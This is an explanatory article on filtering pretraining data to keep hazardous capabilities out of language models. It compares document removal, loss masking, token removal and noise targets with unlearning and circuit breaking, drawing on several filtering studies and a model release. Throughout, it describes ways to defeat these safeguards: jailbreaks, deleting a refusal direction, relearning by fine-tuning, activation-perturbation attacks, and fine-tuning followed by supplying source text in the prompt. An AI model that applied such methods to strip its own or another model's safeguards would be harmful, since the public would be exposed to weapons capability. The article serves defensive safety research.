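# Document removal, token masking and noise targets for keeping hazardous capabilities out of language models

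## How a text teaches a language model, and three ways to prevent it

Pretraining data filtering, when used for safety, means changing the text a language model learns from so that the model never acquires a dangerous capability. For example, a developer may want a model that helps with biology research but not with building a biological weapon. The developer can drop every document that contains weapons-related material, keep the documents but switch off learning on particular words in them, or train the model to predict random noise where those words appear. The capabilities to keep out of the model make up the forget domain, and those to preserve make up the retain domain. Most of the difficulty arises because the same document often contains material from both domains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medicine as the forget domain and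 includes neighbouring biology in the retain domain. Medicine stands in for dangerous capabilities because the models Rathi and Radford had the resources to train are too small to give a signal on the real ones.

### From text to loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons for using tokens instead of words. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so it is often unclear where a word ends. Second, the number of different words keeps growing as a collection of text grows, so any fixed list of words would leave some out, whereas a fixed list of tokens can spell words that did not appear in the model's training text.

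Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, using the cross-entropy loss, which at a single position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

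To lower its loss, a model has to learn facts and skills, even though the training procedure specifies neither. It can give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" only if its weights somehow encode who wrote the essay. It learns the next step of a laboratory protocol in the same way, whether the protocol is for brewing yeast or growing a pathogen.

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model trains on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained model on new data. Developers fine-tune a model on questions with good answers, and then train it to prefer some replies, such as refusals of dangerous requests, over others. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. A prompt doesn't change the weights. A model can use what is in its prompt, which researchers call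 in-context learning, but the effect lasts only while the prompt is there. Changing the training data therefore can't stop a user from pasting a hazardous document into the prompt.

### Why developers act on the data

Refusal training changes what a model does with a capability but leaves the capability in the weights. Rathi and Radford point out that it can be recovered through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals, or through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without bad intent. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the known problem that a model often refuses far fewer harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on text from a specialist field. It also builds on an earlier finding that deleting a single "refusal direction" from a model's output weights reliably disables its safeguards.

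Unlearning is more ambitious. It is further training meant to make a finished model lose the capability itself. The method that Rathi and Radford take as their point of comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU acts on activations, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token on the way to its forecast. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the idea simply: scramble the activations on hazardous text and keep them as they were on everything else. In symbols, RMU minimises

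L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h′(t) − s·u‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

h(t) is the original model's activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h′(t) is the activation of the model under training. The vector u has a fixed random direction, s is a scaling factor, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless and very long vector, which later layers of the model have trouble processing. The second penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

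Li and colleagues tested RMU on WMDP, their set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. On the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, the model Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The overall MMLU score hides some damage to subjects close to the hazardous ones. In a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell sharply. An automated search for jailbreaks extracted the hazardous answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps and got only gibberish from the unlearned one in 2,500, but the trial used just one question from each of two domains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They also state that their work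 does not address relearning in open models.

Unlearning has done worst against relearning, which means fine-tuning a model on forget-domain data to recover what a developer suppressed. None of the unlearning methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), including the paper's own, was robust to small relearning attacks of 200 training steps with eight samples each. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares a model that has unlearned some material with one trained from scratch without it, after fine-tuning both on harmless data that doesn't contain the material. The model trained from scratch should not be able to produce the material, since it was never trained on it, but the unlearned model tends to recover it, so the material must still have been in its weights.

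Some of this fragility may come from current methods rather than from unlearning itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces it to the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which existing methods alter and fine-tuning easily restores. When a method targeted the minor components instead, relearning restored much less of the model's performance on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, though it still restored some.

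The case for acting on the training data is strongest for open-weight models, which *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, defines as models whose parameters anyone may download and adapt. A company that serves its model over the internet can run unlearning just before it puts the model into service, which is the situation Li and colleagues had in mind. It can also repeat the treatment after a customer fine-tunes the model, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that a second application restores part of the effect. The developer of an open-weight model can run unlearning before release, but cannot recall the model afterwards or repeat the treatment on copies that other people have fine-tuned. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it in private for as long as they like. They can do the same to a filtered model, but they have to supply the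 missing knowledge, whereas someone attacking an unlearned model may only have to reactivate knowledge that the model still has.

### Two uses of every token

During pretraining the model always receives the true text up to the current position, whatever it would have predicted there itself. Every token therefore has two roles. In its target role it is the thing to predict. In its context role it is part of what the model reads when predicting each later token. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, who corrupt one role at a time to compare the damage, write the loss with two parallel copies of the text, a context stream c and a target stream y. With a weight w for each position, a single formula covers ordinary training and all the interventions on it:

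L = Σᵢ wᵢ · ( −log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) )

In ordinary training every weight is 1, and both y and c are simply the text x. Suppose now that a classifier has flagged some of the tokens as hazardous. (How it does so, and how often it is wrong, is a separate problem.) The developer can then choose among these settings:

- **Document removal:** w = 0 at every position of a document that contains flagged material, harmless parts included. With no loss anywhere in the document, the contents of y and c make no difference, and in practice the developer just deletes the file.
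- **Loss masking:** w = 0 at the flagged positions and 1 elsewhere. Both y and c remain the true text.
- **Token removal:** w = 0 at the flagged positions, as in loss masking, and c also has a special hidden token in place of each flagged one.
- **Noise target:** w = 1 everywhere and c remains the true text, but at the flagged positions y holds a random or otherwise wrong token.

Loss masking and token removal both avoid training the model to predict flagged tokens, and differ only in whether those tokens stay in the model's input. Rathi and Radford tried both and describe a tradeoff. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the hazardous tokens. Token removal hides them from the model completely but leaves gaps in the text.

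Choosing which tokens count towards the loss in pretraining began as a way to improve data quality. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called selective language modelling, used to train a model named Rho-1. Rho-1 received the full text as input, but the loss counted only on the tokens expected to improve it most, judged by comparison with a reference model trained on high-quality text. On a corpus of mathematical web pages, the method raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by 16.5 percentage points over ordinary training.

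The risk that Rathi and Radford see in masking follows from the formula. Setting w to zero at position k removes only the term in which the flagged token is the target. The token remains in the context of every later term, so gradient descent still adjusts the weights that use it to predict later tokens. The model can therefore still learn what to expect after a passage like this, even though it isn't trained to predict the flagged token at that position.

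### One article under each treatment

A 1,000-token article about the history of a disease might contain a 60-token passage, at positions 501 to 560, that describes how to make the pathogen more dangerous. The other 940 tokens are harmless and worth learning from. If the classifier flags exactly those 60 tokens, the treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment | Useful targets lost (of 940) | Hazardous targets learned (of 60) | What the model reads |
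|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 60 | All 1,000 tokens |
| Document removal | 940 | 0 | Nothing |
| Loss masking | 0 | 0 | All 1,000 tokens |
| Token removal | 0 | 0 | 940 true tokens and 60 hidden ones |
| Noise target | 0 | 0, with 60 wrong targets instead | All 1,000 tokens |

Document removal gives up almost 16 useful targets for each hazardous one it prevents. A developer who finds that loss too large can set the classifier to pass documents that are only 6% hazardous, but then the model trains on the whole hazardous passage. Even sixty hazardous tokens can matter. Rathi and Radford cite the early example of GPT-2, which trained on English documents containing only occasional scraps of French, yet its makers could still get it to produce basic French. A filter that works on whole documents can remove such scraps only by discarding much of the harmless text around them, and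 that loss matters more as good training text becomes scarce.

Loss masking keeps every useful target, but what the model still learns from the masked passage depends on the passage's position. The 500 tokens before it are unaffected, because this kind of model predicts each token only from earlier ones. The 440 tokens after it are all predicted with the passage in context. If they discuss its results, or repeat its terms in a harmless sentence, lowering the loss on them trains the model to make sense of the passage. If the same passage were at the very end of the article, and no other text followed in the same training sequence, no later target would depend on it. Loss masking and token removal would then have exactly the same effect on the weights.

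Token removal closes that route wherever the passage appears, but the model then has to predict the 440 later tokens from poorer context. For example, a sentence that opens with "This method" now refers back to 60 blanks. That sentence still counts as a useful target, so a count of targets understates how much token removal weakens training on the useful text.

Unlike document removal and masking, a noise target penalises the correct prediction at the flagged positions. Masking applies no loss there, so the model can still predict the hazardous words correctly if it has learned them elsewhere. If the noise is drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the model minimises its average loss at those positions by giving every token equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Noise at the start of the passage can also affect predictions after harmless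 text. The model predicts the token at position 501 from 500 harmless ones, so the noise there trains it to predict random tokens after innocent text about a disease. Whether this spreads to other harmless text depends on how well the model can detect from the preceding words that a hazardous passage is about to begin.

The treatments fail in different ways, so researchers testing any of them have three questions to answer. The first is how much collateral loss the intervention causes, meaning the drop in retain-domain capability compared with a model trained on the unfiltered text. They need to check subjects next to the boundary, because a broad average can stay nearly flat while a neighbouring subject collapses, as the virology scores after RMU show. The second is how much context leakage occurs, meaning what the model learns about the forget domain by reading flagged tokens that it never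 has to predict. The loss on those tokens is a poor measure of leakage because loss masking acts on it directly, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

The last question is how much training a filtered model needs to relearn what its developer left out. Anyone with enough forget-domain text and computing power can teach it that material, as they could any other subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tune each model on medical text and record how much training it takes to match a model that had the medical text all along. If it takes very little, the capability was probably still in the weights, but if it takes nearly as much as learning the subject from scratch, the filter has done about as much as a filter can.

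## Removing whole documents: an experiment on biological threat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested document removal with biological threats as the forget domain. The researchers, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline trained on unfiltered text. The others trained on the same number of tokens after a filter had removed every document it flagged. The researchers then tested all the models on biology and tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered ones.

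Training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of English web text, from about 410 million documents. The second, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and the rest mostly research papers, encyclopedia articles and worked examples of following instructions. O'Brien and colleagues followed an open model's recipe but put more science into this stage, so that the baseline would know enough biology for the filter to make a visible difference.

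### A word list and a classifier

The filter first flags any document that contains two or more terms from a blocklist. To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 biothreat-related papers from the collection that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then discarded terms that occur mostly in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178. On a labelled test set, this search found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly", so an ordinary article about public health could easily contain two terms.

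A classifier can then check the flagged documents. For this step, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scores above the threshold, the whole document is removed.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the first-stage documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their weak filter is identical in the first stage but passes flagged annealing documents to the classifier, and it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. They replaced these with other flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same. Even the weak filter is strict, since its classifier's threshold was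 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5 in both stages, the two-step filter removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and less than 1% of the first-stage documents.

Even the most demanding version of the filter, with the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Llama used about two-thirds of that to write and label examples for the classifier, an amount that does not grow with the size of the model being trained. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

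### Scores with and without the filter

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, and three outside language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The second is a cloze test, in which the model sees the question without the list of options. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

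| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Both filtered models scored near chance on the cloze test but stayed above it on multiple choice. The baseline scored 18 points above chance on multiple choice, and the weak filter halved that margin. The remaining margin may partly reflect knowledge that got past the filter and partly test-taking skill, since a question can contain hints that only one or two of the three outside models detected. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that scores dropped because the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models could no longer handle the format. They fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000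 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The strong filter dropped nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one and did no better on multiple choice. It also lowered MMLU by 1.7 points from the baseline, compared with 0.1 for the weak filter. The weak filter's higher general average is little evidence in its favor, because nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The paper gives the baseline's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another, a difference equal to most of the gain.

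Collateral loss is harder to judge in subjects close to the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation in unrelated subjects, and they score high-school and college biology separately as knowledge worth keeping. They leave virology and medical genetics out of that score because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP questions. That is reasonable for a test of harmless biology, but it leaves harmless virology unmeasured, and virology was one of the subjects that RMU damaged most. One would expect the filter to hurt harmless virology too, because its blocklist is wrong more often than it is right. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

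### Relearning after 10,000 steps

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline two safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. The first was circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the best at resisting tampering. Circuit breaking is related to RMU and scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text by turning them at right angles to their original direction. The second safeguard combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's activations in whatever way best brings out the unwanted answers, and the model learns not to give those answers anyway.

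Before any attack, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well, with circuit breaking somewhat better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the cloze test. Filtering held up better on average against an automated search for a prompt that draws out correct answers, but circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and O'Brien and colleagues report that their advantage over the post-training safeguards was more than a factor of ten. They trained each model for two passes over the biothreat papers in the WMDP collection, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They did this four times per model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones. Most earlier attacks of this kind ran for 1,600 steps or fewer. The longest ran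 for 3,000 steps and used one example per step, compared with 16 in this experiment.

In the most telling comparison, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biothreat papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change. Models trained to unlearn knowledge also tend to recover it when fine-tuned on harmless data, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than having it suppressed.

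One attack did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, and by a surprising amount, but it failed on the cloze test. It adds an optimised disturbance to the model's activations while the model reads the prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice scores under their attacks may therefore overstate how much biology a model has recovered.

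Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is very little protection when measured in computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training a model from scratch took more than 15,000 processor-hours on a slightly older type of processor. The attack used about one token of text for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at almost no extra cost.

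O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. Making the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for what an attacker would want. In their test, the attacker had it for free, and it included papers from which the questions were written. This makes the test demanding, since few real attackers would have a corpus so well matched to their goal, but it also leaves the argument about cost untested. They note that nobody knows how the effort put into such a corpus relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. An attacker with a smaller or messier collection might recover much less knowledge, or might find that a few hundred good documents are enough to recover most of it.

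### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To find out how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biothreat-related papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, much as the baseline did.

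The test is limited because every answer is in the passage, so a model can succeed by matching an option to a sentence. Combining many papers to solve a problem that none of them covers is a different task, and may well need background knowledge that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That argument is weaker for a reader who can't follow the paper, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

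Circuit breaking and filtering fail in different situations, so it makes sense to use both. Models with circuit breaking answered the biology questions incorrectly even when the abstract was in the prompt, because the scrambling applies to hazardous text from any source. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to filtered models, the combination also resisted the 16-example prompts and the disturbance of activations better than filtering alone, and did about as well on everything else.

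The combination failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract. No model in the study withstood this attack. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use the text it is given. For open-weight models, then, adding circuit breaking mostly protects against people who don't fine-tune. A company that keeps its weights private is better placed, and may even want a model that can use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect the model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

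### Documents that are deliberately false

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching models false information would help more than only leaving out true information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers in two ways. One version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The other kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced its content with jumbled school-level material about the parts of a cell. They mixed one version or the other into the annealing text of strongly filtered models.

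The false documents didn't work. They seemed to slow relearning a little on the multiple-choice test, but on the other measures they were more likely to raise a filtered model's biothreat score than to lower it. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues because researchers at Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents.

They offer two speculative explanations. The false papers still contained a lot of biological vocabulary, which may have made the models better at spotting which answer sounds right. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors were inconsistent across papers. A model that reads many papers with different wrong values for the same quantity has no single false value to learn, whereas the Anthropic work had aimed at coherent beliefs. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of producing falsehoods at scale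 than against the idea of misinforming a model. It also does not settle whether noise targets work, because false papers are fluent text that teaches a model how papers in the field are written, which random tokens do not.

### Limits of the design

The study filtered training data only by removing whole documents. The models therefore never saw the hazardous tokens in those documents, either as context or as prediction targets, and they also lost the harmless text around them. The experiment can't show which of these changes caused the models' ignorance, or how much of the discarded 8% needed to be removed. Rathi and Radford cite the study as a sign that filtering works, and their own experiments on medical text compare removing documents with intervening on tokens.

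The WMDP questions are also only a proxy for hazardous capability, since they don't test whether a model can plan an experiment, find out why one failed or guide a beginner through it. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist and classifier from the same collection of papers that the questions were based on, so the filter targeted roughly the material that the questions cover. It's unclear how well it would remove hazardous biology that the makers of WMDP didn't think of.

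The models were also weak. The baseline scored 53% on the full WMDP biology question set, while Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly available model of similar size, scored 72%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training soon after the score passed 50%, to save computing power for more filtering runs. A model that reasons better might reconstruct some of the missing facts from the general biology it keeps, and tests on models this small could hardly show that.

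### A smaller drop at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their forget domain was wider, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They too trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples.

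Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions to produce the harmless ones, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counts as harmful, classified these examples best. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 would mean that it missed nothing and flagged nothing by mistake. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model for the first pass and tried Sonnet as a second check on what it flagged. The second check made the filtering worse, and models trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues therefore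 used the small model alone. They think the second check failed because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which they had compared the classifiers.

With that filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction in the paper's summary. At the same setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or the chemistry and biology questions they considered most at risk. Across other settings, the mathematics results were noisy, and filtering sometimes hurt and sometimes helped.

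On the full set of WMDP biology questions, including those answerable by shortcuts, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 46% of the baseline's margin over chance, and the weak one removed 42%. Their results are therefore closer to those of Chen and colleagues than the raw drops suggest (12 or 13 points against 3), although the two studies cover different subjects. Anthropic's unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the filter had little to remove. The difference may also reflect how strict the filters were, because Chen and colleagues chose their threshold to spare useful science, while O'Brien and colleagues set theirs to miss as little hazardous material as possible. Chen and colleagues did not test relearning or hazardous text in the prompt, and name both as future work. Their result supports the claim that a filter can lower a score with little loss of other capabilities,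 but does not show whether the effect lasts.

### Filters in released models

Several developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from the pretraining data of their released models. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, including the one for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. They found that none of these documents gives precise details of what or how much the developer filtered, or how anyone checked that the filter had worked.

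Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published more when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the general coding tasks.

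Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. K3 was already capable in this area, since it outperformed the open-weight model that had led in cyber capability as of June 2026 in tests published by NIST, the US standards agency.

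The uncut version scored 57 points higher than K3. The released model scored 48 points higher than K3, so about five-sixths of the improvement came without the security data. The drop looks larger as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that still succeeds at four out of five tasks remains a capable attacker.

Most of the skill is probably ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in a program means reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, running it and revising failed attempts, which is also how programmers fix bugs. Moonshot kept the data that teaches this, as any company selling a coding model would. Maier says the model also receives the program's source code and a short hint, so much of what it needs is already in the prompt, as in the open-book biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge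 found in only a small part of the training text. That description fits facts about a particular pathogen better than it fits skill at debugging.

The 81% has two other possible explanations, which Moonshot's comparison can't separate from the overlap with programming. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. The cuts came after K3's pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security was still in the weights, and more training on coding could have made the model better at using it. Second, the filter may have missed relevant material. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to filter the pretraining data as well and train again from scratch, which is expensive at nearly 3 trillion parameters.

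AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already existed. By that modest standard, the cuts mattered. On Moonshot's test, a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which is below the uncut version and above the released one. But anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can put security exercises back through fine-tuning, and would start with a model that already scores 81%. They would be adding practice, whereas the people attacking O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had to teach the subject.

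## Documents against tokens: an experiment on medical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues removed only whole documents. Rathi and Radford applied document removal, loss masking and token removal separately to one collection of web pages, and compared the resulting models with one trained on the full collection. They were motivated by GPT-2, which had learned basic French from scraps of text that a document filter would have struggled to catch.

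### Medicine out, biology in

Rathi and Radford drew the line between medicine and biology mostly from the topics of the exam questions they later used as tests. Their medical category covered symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, the drug industry, medical devices, human physiology, immunology, neurology, medical genetics and virology. They counted psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, pregnancy and health policy as non-medical, along with any biochemistry or genetics that isn't medical.

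Drawing the line this way gives cleaner results than a real developer could expect, because the filter and the tests use the same definition of medicine. The filter of O'Brien and colleagues had a similar advantage. The definition also avoids a question their study left open, about the loss of harmless virology knowledge. Here all virology belongs to the forget domain, so losing the harmless parts does not count as collateral loss.

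Rathi and Radford trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. They built small classifiers to score each document and each token for medical content. They measured capability mainly by the models' loss on text they had not trained on, drawn from medicine, biology and less closely related subjects.

### Where the medical words are

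Medical tokens were spread across most of the documents. Only about 23% of documents contained no token that the token classifier labelled medical, and in 37% of all documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

Document removal therefore deletes about one harmless token for every medical one, and it still leaves a lot of medicine in the training text. If 77% of the documents contain at least one medical token and the filter removes 18% of all documents, at least 59% of the original documents stay in with some medical tokens. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% stay in even though more than a tenth of their tokens are medical. Some of these scattered tokens are surely labelling errors, and a stray "hospital" teaches very little medicine. But a page about a footballer's career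 may explain a torn ligament and its treatment in a few sentences, and a document classifier has no good way to handle such a page.

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness, which caught between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical text, which should be high, and on the text to be preserved, which should be low. Stricter filters raised both losses. For the same rise in medical loss, filtering tokens raised the loss on preserved text less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that a developer can do better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

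Rathi and Radford found that stricter token filters still lowered performance across the board. A filter that catches half of all tokens in this collection must catch many harmless ones, since fewer than two-fifths of the documents are at least one-tenth medical.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

The study's best-known result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters. Document removal produced a slowdown of about 30-fold at the same size. Loss masking also beat document removal, with consistently higher loss on medical text.

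A slowdown compares a filtered model with a smaller or less trained unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford first trained unfiltered models with different amounts of computation and plotted their medical loss against it. With both scales logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = k · C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, k is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. The researchers then measured the medical loss of a filtered model trained with computation C and read off the line how much computation C′ an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is S = C / C′. A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model needs one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text equally well.

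To convert this into a difference in loss, note that the filtered model has the loss of an unfiltered model trained with C/S:

L_filtered(C) = k · (C/S)^(−α) = S^α · L(C)

The filtered model's loss is therefore S^α times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. Exponents in such power laws are small. Assuming α = 0.05 for illustration, 7,000^0.05 is about 1.56, so the 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss only about 56% higher.

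| Method | Slowdown | Loss ratio if α = 0.05 | Loss ratio if α = 0.10 | Unfiltered model with the same medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document removal | About 30 | 1.19 | 1.41 | About 330 million parameters |
| Token removal | Over 7,000 | 1.56 | 2.42 | About 22 million parameters |

The last column assumes that a developer increases training text in proportion to the number of parameters, as is common. Computation then grows with the square of the model's size, so dividing computation by 7,000 means dividing the size by about 84. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal therefore predicts roughly as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters.

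A 56% higher loss is still a large difference for a language model. Suppose the unfiltered model has a medical loss of 2.3, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 10% at a typical position. A 56% higher loss would be about 3.6, which corresponds to a probability just under 3%.

The slowdown S is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. It equals the loss ratio raised to the power 1/α, or to the twentieth power if α is 0.05, so a 1% error in the loss changes the slowdown by about 22%. The figure for token removal also depends on the very low end of the baseline's line, around models smaller than the 61-million-parameter ones. "Thousands" is therefore a safer reading than 7,000.

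Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grows with scale, because the medical loss of the filtered models falls with a smaller exponent than that of the unfiltered ones. If the exponents are β for the filtered models and α for the unfiltered ones, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). With an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.03, for example, ten times the computation would multiply the slowdown by about 2.5. Rathi and Radford describe this as filtering getting more effective with scale, but larger filtered models still have a lower medical loss than smaller ones.

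When the filtering starts also matters. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford switched on loss masking at different points in training. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the masking about ten times less effective, measured by slowdown. A developer who filtered only the last part of the training data to save effort would lose most of the benefit.

### Why a high loss can mislead

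Loss on medical text is a convenient measure, but it overstates how well loss masking removes medical knowledge. A model trained with loss masking has medical words in its input but is never trained to predict them, and this loss measures how well it predicts them.

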